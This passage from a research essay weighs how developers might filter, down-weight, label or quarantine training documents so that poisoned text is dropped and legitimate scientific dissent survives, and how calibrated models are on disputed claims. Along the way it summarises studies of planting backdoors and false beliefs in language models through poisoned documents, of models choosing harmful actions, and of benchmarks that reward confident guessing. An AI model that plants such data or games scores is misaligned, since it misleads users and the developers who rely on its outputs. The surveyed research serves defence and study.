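The rule treats each document separately, but poisoned documents often work together. In the backdoor experiments described earlier, 100 planted documents had no effect and 250 succeeded, so one such document does almost no harm by itself. When documents appear to share an origin, it makes more sense to apply the rule to the whole group. This is also true of dissenting papers, because four separate estimates of R would understate the damage from deleting all four papers on the infection.

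### Six treatments

The table shows how removal, down-weighting and labeling would each affect the two thousand invented articles about a blood-pressure drug and the four papers on the infection.

| Treatment | The two thousand drug articles | The four papers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Have no effect if the filter finds them | Disappear if the filter flags them |
| Collapsing duplicates | Pasted copies shrink to one, reworded ones stay | Stay unchanged |
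| Down-weighting | Have less influence each, but may still dominate the subject | May become too faint to learn from |
| Source labels | Are easy to group if they share a website | Stay, with their source attached |
| Quarantine and review | Stay out of training | Return if a reviewer clears them |
| Correction in fine-tuning | Remain in the model, which learns not to repeat them | Remain in the model |

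Collapsing duplicates is the safest of these options for dissent, because one copy of everything remains and nobody has to judge whether it is true. It is also routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate text so that the Beam language model would memorise less. The other safety filters it lists cover personal data and sexual or similar material, not false claims.

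Down-weighting looks like a natural compromise, but simple arithmetic counts against it. Give a document a weight w between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept in full), and suppose that harm and benefit both rise in proportion to the weight:

expected cost = w × q × A + (1 − w) × (1 − q) × R

This is a straight line in w, so its lowest point is always at one end, and no partial weight does better than the better of keeping the document in full and removing it. A partial weight helps only if a little exposure preserves most of the value of a dissenting document while causing little of the harm of a poisoned one.

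The harm from poisoned text seems to follow the opposite pattern. When Graf and colleagues planted praise for certain companies, a hundredfold increase in the planted text less than doubled the effect on their two largest models. Cutting such text to a hundredth of its weight would therefore leave more than half its effect. Down-weighting is more useful for text that repeats one piece of evidence. If ten articles describe the same experiment, giving each a tenth of the normal weight keeps all their wording and arguments without counting the experiment ten times.

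### What removal achieves

The best evidence on removal comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test that required them to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear drop. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

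The ignorance also lasted when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

That durability is welcome to someone worried about weapons, but it also means that mistakenly removing scientific dissent may be hard to repair. A developer could probably still teach a model one missing claim, since other researchers have planted single false facts by fine-tuning on 10,000 documents. Restoring a whole body of knowledge appears to be harder, and few dissenting schools have produced close to 300 million tokens of text.

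Supplying the missing text in the prompt worked much better. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the models answered well. They suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A similar library of disputed scientific papers could be open to everyone. A chatbot could consult the papers on the infection when a user asked about them, but this would help only users who already knew there was something to ask about.

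The team also had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them false, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This did not substantially suppress the unwanted knowledge, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the errors were too unsystematic to create a coherent false belief. That fits Krestnikov's finding that random errors have much less effect than consistent ones.

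### Training without a filter

A developer might instead keep everything and expect the model to learn well despite any bad documents. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found some support for this. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped.

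The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because a shuffled sentence about Paris still links the city with France.

Removing the filter improves a model only when it is trained with a great deal of computation. From samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that training on the full 240-trillion-token archive would begin to outperform training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. Most developers will therefore have reason to filter for quality for some years.

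The study measured how well models predicted three collections of clean text and how they scored on common benchmarks. It did not measure whether the models' statements were true. A model can predict well-written prose accurately and still repeat an invented side effect. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if the sentence appears often enough in its training data, and they warn that false text resembling good text could do harm.

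They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages sharing unusual keywords with exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. Contradicting pages were even rarer in world religions, astronomy and college biology.

These figures are reassuring about textbook facts, which many honest pages cover, but they are weak evidence about subjects that few pages cover. The archive also dates from before 2023, and machine-written articles were less common then. The count doesn't separate dissent from error, since a paper that correctly challenged a textbook answer would count as a contradiction.

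### Keeping bad text and correcting the model later

Training on toxic text can make a model easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below are from ToxiGen, a toxicity test scored from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

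| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the pattern in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the calculations away from it. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before correction, but less toxic afterward. Li and colleagues think a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. Strong steering damaged the model's general ability to predict text, and with steering, the benefit of including 4chan data began to shrink once it made up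 more than 10% of the training data.

These results seem to contradict the case for removing text about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering affects toxicity and scientific knowledge differently. In their account, toxicity is a propensity, a general way of behaving that does not depend on exact facts, and a model may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning it.

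If they are right, an invented link between a drug and hearing loss counts as knowledge, and removing the articles that claim it should keep a model from learning it. The habit of accepting whatever a medical-sounding article claims is closer to a propensity. A model might learn to resist bad arguments better if it had seen some, along with text explaining what was wrong with them. But the drug articles use the same wording as honest ones, so a model can't learn to recognise them by their wording, as it can with abuse.

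Correcting specific false claims had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. A developer also has to know about a false claim before writing examples that correct it.

Another option is to add good text instead of removing bad text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this on text about how AI systems behave. Given scenarios with an acceptable action and a harmful one, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the figure to 31%, while keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

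The figures were 40%, 22% and 6% on scenarios that the added documents did not cover. The advantage also persisted after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues were trying to change behaviour, so their results may not apply to beliefs about medicine. Still, adding accurate articles about a drug would avoid the risk of deleting honest ones. It would work best on subjects with little coverage, where a few new articles can change the balance.

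Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, attached comments to harmful documents instead of deleting them. A language model wrote the comments, which averaged 53 tokens and discussed each document in light of a written set of values. The researchers also annotated an equal amount of harmless text, bringing the annotated share to about 10% of all documents. Models trained this way resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than models trained on ordinary or filtered text.

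A dissenting paper could carry a similar comment giving the main objection and any reply. But a person or a model has to write that comment, and a model writing in 1984 would probably have sided with Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's critics.

### Source labels

A source label can be simpler than a comment, such as a line at the top of a document giving its website, its date or a rating. Labels help only if models learn to treat text differently according to its source. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues provided early evidence that models can do this in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, in which two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one publication or the other.

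The researchers then asked about the remaining 20. When the unattributed text had sided with TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave the TechNews description in 92% of cases, compared with 60% when both publications were equally reliable. This test only required the model to recall the descriptions. Early results were inconclusive when it also had to act on them.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text that gave famous people meaningless aliases. Each alias had a definition, such as "xyz means Cleopatra", preceded by a random six-character tag. Definitions with one tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers in the training text, and definitions with another tag never did. In a second round of training, the model saw new definitions without any related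 questions. It learned more from new definitions with the tag used for the consistent definitions in the first round.

A label can change how much a model learns from a document, as well as what it says about the source. The effect was small and appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one test, the model learned more from documents with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

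In both experiments, however, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. A journal that published correct but unpopular findings would disagree with that text and look unreliable. Models that judge sources this way could penalise the dissenters a developer wanted to protect.

Later researchers tried labels in pretraining, mostly to make it faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address at the start of its text, then leaving the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model can work without them. Tests with scrambled addresses helped to show that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from the meaning of the address.

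According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while labels for topic or quality made no noticeable difference to speed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores speed up training only if they are finely graded. The most obvious design, a bare "reliable" or "unreliable" label, therefore has the least support, because it is about as coarse as a label can be. These findings are about training speed and don't show that a model would discount a false claim from a badly rated site.

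*JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest labelling trial aimed at trustworthiness. A team at China Mobile continued training a 35-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens with labels for date, author, publisher, authority and safety risk. The resulting model scored 1.79% higher on safety and trustworthiness tests than a Qwen model of similar size. The two models also differed in their other training data and fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the labels' effect.

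Feng and colleagues want the labels in that project to make a model more cautious about claims from a preprint archive than about claims from a respected journal. This is sensible on average, but it would count against Lawrence Morley, whose paper on the sea floor was correct even though two journals rejected it. They also give a "political criticism website" as an example of a source that may signal a safety risk.

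Labeling documents for toxicity has had uneven results. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that marks each training document as toxic or non-toxic, then prompts the trained model for non-toxic text. It cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but the score on a second test fell only from 31.2 to 30.1.

Models also handle stated reliability badly when it appears in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a predicted answer and being told how often the predictor was right. An accuracy of 25% is chance level with four options, so the prediction contains no information. At 0%, a sensible reader would rule out the predicted answer. Both models still shifted substantially towards it in both cases. If training labels work similarly, a warning on a poisoned article would only partly offset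 the article's influence.

An attacker might also tamper with the labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) proposes that fact-checking systems should base the verdict on the evidence, and use the labels only to decide how confident to be and whether to look for more evidence. Swapping the "high" and "low" labels on a set of sources should then not change the verdict. This would suit the four papers on the infection, because a low rating for their journal would lead the system to search further rather than reject them.

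Labels that record facts, such as a publication date, a retraction notice or a trial's registration number, are probably safer than labels that record judgements, such as "unreliable", because the facts stay correct however the dispute is resolved. A judgement may have to change after a model has already trained on it.

### Quarantine

Quarantine means keeping a suspicious document out of training but storing it, with the reason, for later review. Its advantage follows from the removal rule. If a wrongly quarantined document comes back after a while, only part of its value is lost. Call that part d. The threshold becomes

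q > d × R ÷ (A + d × R)

If A and R are equal and the delay reduces the document's value by a fifth, the threshold falls from 50% to 17%. A developer can therefore quarantine documents that are not suspicious enough to delete.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a working system for filtering a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. When a content filter rejects a file, the software records the rejection and the filter's settings. If Kocur later loosens a filter, the files that only the stricter setting had excluded are considered again. If Kocur tightens a filter, the software applies the new setting to everything already in the corpus.

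Small changes in those settings can matter a lot. One filter identified Polish text by its share of very common words, and Kocur set the minimum at 3%. A minimum of 5% would have discarded 373 files, including Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, which Kocur calls the densest available source of what a nineteenth-century Pole knew. The encyclopedia also seemed to contain the date 1989, because the scanning software had misread 1289. Kocur put such cases on a published review list and kept them in the corpus.

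Review is the main expense of quarantine. At one hour each, the 58,500 flagged documents in the worked case would occupy about 30 full-time reviewers for a year. Without review, quarantine has the same effect as removal and adds storage costs. A developer could first review documents that report original data on subjects where little else exists, since these have the highest R. New evidence, such as a replication or a retraction, could bring others back automatically.

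Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, which suggests that a developer could reinstate papers after they pass review, without retraining the model from scratch. Minder and colleagues found that late additions were enough to make a model resist attacks but did little to change its values. Neither team tested scientific claims.

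### Testing a filter on the past

The figures in the worked case are guesses, but a developer could replace some of them with measurements by running a filter on old text. The audit described earlier compares dissenting papers with conventional ones, using only text from their own time. The developer could add known frauds to that audit and count how many later-accepted claims, honest failures, conventional papers and frauds the filter keeps.

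For the end of 1913, the later-accepted claims could include Peyton Rous's 1911 report that something smaller than a cell transmits cancer between chickens. Many researchers doubted it, but Rous received a Nobel Prize for the work in 1966. The honest failures could include René Blondlot's N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that does not exist. Piltdown Man, an apparent human ancestor announced in December 1912, would be an example of poison. Somebody had combined a human skull with an ape's jaw, and researchers did not expose the fraud until 1953. Many leading British experts believed in Piltdown Man, so a filter that favored agreement with experts might well keep documents supporting it and flag Rous's report.

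Models trained only on old text would keep hindsight out of the classifier. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Kocur describes two other families, Ranke-4B and ChronoGPT. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which covers much of the early argument over continental drift. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers could use the 2019 version to score the first papers on airborne spread of COVID-19. Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper falls in the gap between the two families' cutoffs.

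Luo and colleagues have already made the kind of measurement the test needs. They gave TypewriterLM descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated how surprising each one was to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, but changed little over time for a modern model. This measure is a form of loss, which some filters use to decide what to discard. Applying it to scientific papers from around 1913 would show which ones a loss-based filter of the time would have discarded. Luo's team tested events, and Kocur tested vocabulary and spelling, so neither study shows how a filter would have treated claims that experts later accepted.

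Later knowledge can leak into an old corpus through library stamps, modern introductions and wrong dates. Luo and colleagues report that another team's model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. Leakage would make a filter appear to penalize successful dissent less than it really did.

The composition of the corpus could also distort the results. Books make up more than 99% of TypewriterLM's training text and Royal Society papers only 0.13%, so the model may score any technical paper as surprising, orthodox or not. The test therefore needs conventional papers for comparison. Libraries also tend to preserve the work of respected authors better than that of discredited ones, so a sample of surviving dissent probably contains too much that later succeeded.

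The test would need a fair number of cases. If a filter kept 48 of 60 papers whose claims experts later accepted, the papers' survival rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Historians would have to agree on what the consensus was in each field, and on which claims later won acceptance, before anyone ran the filter.

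## Calibrated confidence on disputed scientific claims

People will ask a model whether disputed claims are true, however its developer handled the training documents, and its answers will express some degree of confidence. The model is calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of 200 claims a 30% chance of being true, about 60 of them will be true.

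### The Brier score

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasting. Let p be the probability that a model gives to a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Then

Brier score = average of (p − y)² over all the claims

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the evidence supports a probability b and the model states p, the expected score is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². This is lowest when p equals b, so neither exaggerating nor hedging can improve the expected score.

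Grouping the claims by their stated probability splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between the stated probability in each group and the share of its claims that proved true, so a perfectly calibrated model has a reliability of 0. Resolution is the average squared difference between the share of true claims in each group and the share among all claims. It is high when a model separates true claims from false ones. Uncertainty depends only on the claims and equals r(1 − r), where r is the share of all claims that are true.

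A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no resolution. The table compares three models on 100 dissenting claims, of which 3 prove right. (The 3% is only for illustration.)

| Probabilities given | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.0291 |
| 30% to ten claims that include the three, 0% to the rest | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0291 | 0.0210 |
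| 0% to every claim | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.0300 |

The first two models are both calibrated, but only the second helps identify which dissenting claims are true. A researcher using the first might have to test all 100 claims to find the three true ones, while the second narrows the search to ten.

The third model dismisses all dissent, yet its score is only 0.0009 worse than the first model's, because ignoring true dissent barely affects this measure when such dissent is rare. Developers could report resolution separately, or add the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on a claim that proves true. They would also need many resolved claims, because three successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%.

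### Document share, expert share and probability

A figure such as 3% could mean the share of documents that assert a claim, the share of experts who accept it, or the probability that it is true given the evidence. These can differ widely. In the earlier example of a rarely prescribed drug, 80% of the documents report an invented harm, but hardly any specialists believe the claim, and the probability that it is true is close to zero. In the COVID-19 survey described earlier, 93.2% of scientists agreed that a virus causes the disease, but the probability that it does is much closer to 100%.

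The same level of expert agreement can imply very different probabilities that a claim is true, depending on how independent the experts are. Suppose 60 of 100 experts accept a claim, 40 reject it, and nothing else favours either side. If they judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the claim is 98% likely to be true. If the 60 all relied on one review article and the 40 on another, equally reliable one, the probability is 50%. Vickers's 95% criterion is also a share of experts, so it does not give a probability directly.

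The share of documents supporting a claim depends partly on what researchers are studying. In the superconductivity literature that Cheng and colleagues mapped, magnetic explanations gained support rapidly after the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s. An older explanation based on vibrations in the crystal regained support in the early 2000s, when a different material attracted attention. These shares are also not probabilities, because each paper supported an average of 1.79 of the nine explanations.

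Equal numbers of documents can also hide unequal evidence. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, assembled 920 pairs of documents, one answering yes and one answering no to the same health question. Scientific evidence supported "no" in 73.5% of the pairs. A model that reported the document share would say 50% every time. (The researchers paired the documents deliberately, so the equal split is not an estimate of what the web contains.)

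Training mostly aims at the first two quantities. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, as Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors showed. Fine-tuning on graded answers moves a model towards whatever the graders accept. Graders who follow the textbooks will teach the model to report expert opinion as if it were the probability of truth, which matters mainly on disputed questions.

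### What studies of model calibration have found

Most calibration tests also judge correctness by accepted answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) define a correct answer by "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. That is a bad sign for disputed science, where the true explanation may be one that nobody has proposed.

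Versions of these models that had learned from people's preferences between answers looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, largely corrected this. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of exam questions similarly rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after fine-tuning. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), later research by Xie and colleagues explains the pattern: training a model to imitate example text tends to keep it calibrated, while training it to maximise a reward makes it overconfident.

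In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination on the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would raise the average score only when p exceeded c ÷ (1 + c), which is 90% for a nine-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for made-up answers would not outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing. Under the usual scoring, a model asked whether an infection causes the disease in the opening example gets full marks for a flat "no" and no extra credit for mentioning doubt.

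*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between 15 models tested on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Lower scores are better, and a model that guessed at random among four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, the worst at 0.367.

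*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The study about the seventeen-year-old tested whether six models could judge an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong.

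A model's calibration on questions with known answers is a poor guide to its calibration on unsettled ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case, open mathematical conjectures, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, then try to resolve them. After they excluded those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model resolved nine of these, with computer-checked proofs.

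| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than assigning 50% to every conjecture. Its components, calculated from the table, are a reliability of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093, so nearly all the avoidable error is overconfidence. The model's confidence was still useful for ranking the conjectures, since it resolved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70.

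Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct when there is a record of past results, because readers can treat a stated 80% as somewhat more than a third, but no such record exists for scientific dissent. The study also measured whether the model could settle a conjecture, not whether the conjecture is true.

### Forecasting whether studies will replicate

Scientific disputes can take decades to resolve, but repeating a published study with new data, known as replication, can produce an answer in months. The largest set of replications for this purpose comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results.

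*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the 274 claims SCORE's researchers retested replicated (55.1%), or 49% when counted by paper. Both figures define success as a statistically significant result in the original direction. Across thirteen ways of judging success, the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A model that gave every claim a 55% chance of replicating would therefore look calibrated under the significance definition but badly overconfident under the definition that yields 28.6%.

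SCORE collected human forecasts from prediction markets and small groups. Market participants traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so the price served as a probability. The groups discussed each claim and gave estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports an AUC of 0.76 for both methods. This is the chance that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that failed, and random forecasts score 0.5. The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and the groups 68%, though the researchers had only 37 replications to check them against.

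Earlier prediction markets did about as well, with 73% accuracy across 103 replications, according to Twardy's *Predicting replicability* (2021). But when most studies fail to replicate, betting on failure every time also does well. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* found that markets on one large psychology project were not significantly better than that rule. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found some predictive power but concluded that running the replication is much more informative.

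Automated forecasts have been weaker. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* describes three systems funded by SCORE, none of which could separate claims that replicated from those that did not. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) tested an artificial market of trading programs. According to a review on PREReview, final prices for 30 claims all fell between about 0.62 and 0.76, so the market predicted success every time and, like the model that gave 3% to everything, had almost no resolution.

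The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to do better with any automated method, including language models. The centre reported the later rounds in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
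| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the claims rated highest and lowest (top and bottom fifths) | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

The teams received the first round's outcomes before the second round, which probably helped. Their third-round forecasts still separated the claims fairly well but were too high, perhaps because the teams had learned from rounds in which more studies replicated. The centre wants scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such systems to evaluate research.

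Leakage from training data is unlikely to explain the improvement. The first round's outcomes were unpublished when the teams made their forecasts, and the second round's deadline was in January 2026, almost three months before SCORE published its results.

These systems do not clearly outperform people. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median AUC of 0.66 in the second round, compared with 0.76 for SCORE's human forecasters on a different set of claims. The best systems matched or beat earlier forecasts for the same claims, depending on the comparison.

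### Predicting the results of new experiments

In another kind of test, models predict results they could not yet have read. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test built from 200 recent abstracts. Each question paired a real abstract with a version that had a different result. The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists, and both groups were right more often when they were more confident. Models fine-tuned for chat did worse than the originals.

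The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract. However, they may not have reasoned as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. The same questions tended to be hard for different models (an average correlation of 0.75), so using several models gives fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

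Predicting a result is harder than picking out the abstract that reports it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Models from late 2025 got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. Some models, such as GPT-5.2, had training data from after March 2025 that may have included the answers, but this would have raised their scores, which were still low.

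Results in social science are more encouraging. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that GPT-4 predicted 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts. The model did well even on studies not yet public at its training cutoff, but systematically overestimated effect sizes.

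Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on trials whose plans were public but whose results appeared only after each model's cutoff. Across 862 effects, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect from the other papers. Vivalt also asked each of six models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five models' ranges contained it 74.7% to 82.9% of the time, and only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, fell clearly short at 65.3%. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the models' uncertainty was informative as well as roughly calibrated.

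Vivalt's checks for leakage were unusually thorough. They included searching for earlier talks and abstracts that had revealed results, asking the models to report any result they recalled, and repeating the analysis without the papers that each model had forecast best. But the study compared the models with simple statistical rules, not with economists working on the same questions.

These results may differ from the overconfidence about conjectures because they involve a different kind of question. Economists run many similar trials, so a model can learn how large such effects usually are, but a new theory of a disease has few close precedents. A forecaster can also do well on ordinary experiments by following the prevailing view, because most results fit it. None of these studies tested the ability to predict whether an accepted scientific view would be overturned, which would matter most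 for dissent.

### Confidence about claims whose supporters are missing

A developer who has removed most papers supporting a dissenting claim may still want the model to give that claim a fair probability. If the developer knows how often the filter removed papers on each side, they can reverse part of the distortion. Suppose 80 papers support the standard view and 20 oppose it, and the filter removes 5% of the supporting papers and half of the opposing ones. That leaves 76 and 10, so apparent support for the standard view rises from 80% to 88%. Dividing each count by the share that survived recovers the original 80 and 20. The developer could restore this balance by giving each surviving dissenting paper 1.9 times the weight of a paper supporting the standard view.

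Reweighting works only if some of the 20 papers survive. Even then, it restores only the share of documents, not the arguments in the ten missing papers.

Removing papers from a small literature can also make a model less accurate about it. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even when its corpus contains none, especially about arbitrary facts it has seen only once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in a corpus, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A dissenting school's data and case histories include arbitrary facts of this kind. If a filter left only one of the four papers on the infection, the model would be more likely to invent details when asked what the doctors had found.

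Fine-tuning could teach a model that a few per cent of dissenting claims prove right. The model might then be calibrated about dissent as a whole, like the one that gave every claim a 3% chance of being right, but it would lack the information to tell a careful paper from a crank's.

Supplying the papers in the prompt could restore some of that information. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate whether they knew an answer, and the estimates rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant source material. The health questions in *HealthContradict* show why the prompt should include both sides. GPT-4o answered 77.5% correctly without documents and 64.5% when it saw only the incorrect document. With both, it answered 94.5% correctly if the correct document came first and 81.1% if it came second. The drop from one-sided evidence is probably exaggerated, since the researchers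 told the model to answer from the documents.

Even an unfiltered corpus omits some evidence, because journals prefer positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models therefore overestimate how often experiments succeed, and proposes testing this on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. GPT-4's inflated effect sizes are consistent with this, as is SCORE's finding that replicated effects averaged less than half the original size. A filter that favoured well-cited papers in leading journals could worsen this bias.

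A model may sometimes detect that its training lacked something. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with similar abilities but different training data, and each was slightly better at predicting which questions it could answer than which the other could. That ability might help with a subject the filter had removed entirely. Removing the four papers on the infection would not leave a gap to detect, because the standard explanation would remain in the training data.

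Developers could measure the effect by extending the test on old text described earlier. They would train one small model with the filter and one without, then score the probabilities each gave to the dissenting claims of the time. If the filtered model had lower resolution, the difference would show how much useful information the filter had removed. None of the calibration studies described here made that comparison.

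## How a fine-tuned model should present minority views, and who decides

A calibrated probability is only part of a useful answer. Someone who asks what causes a disease may also want to know what most specialists think, who disagrees and on what evidence, but a short reply can't include much of this. Developers decide what to include mostly during fine-tuning, through the rules they write for the model and the example answers they reward.

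### Four rules for a disputed question

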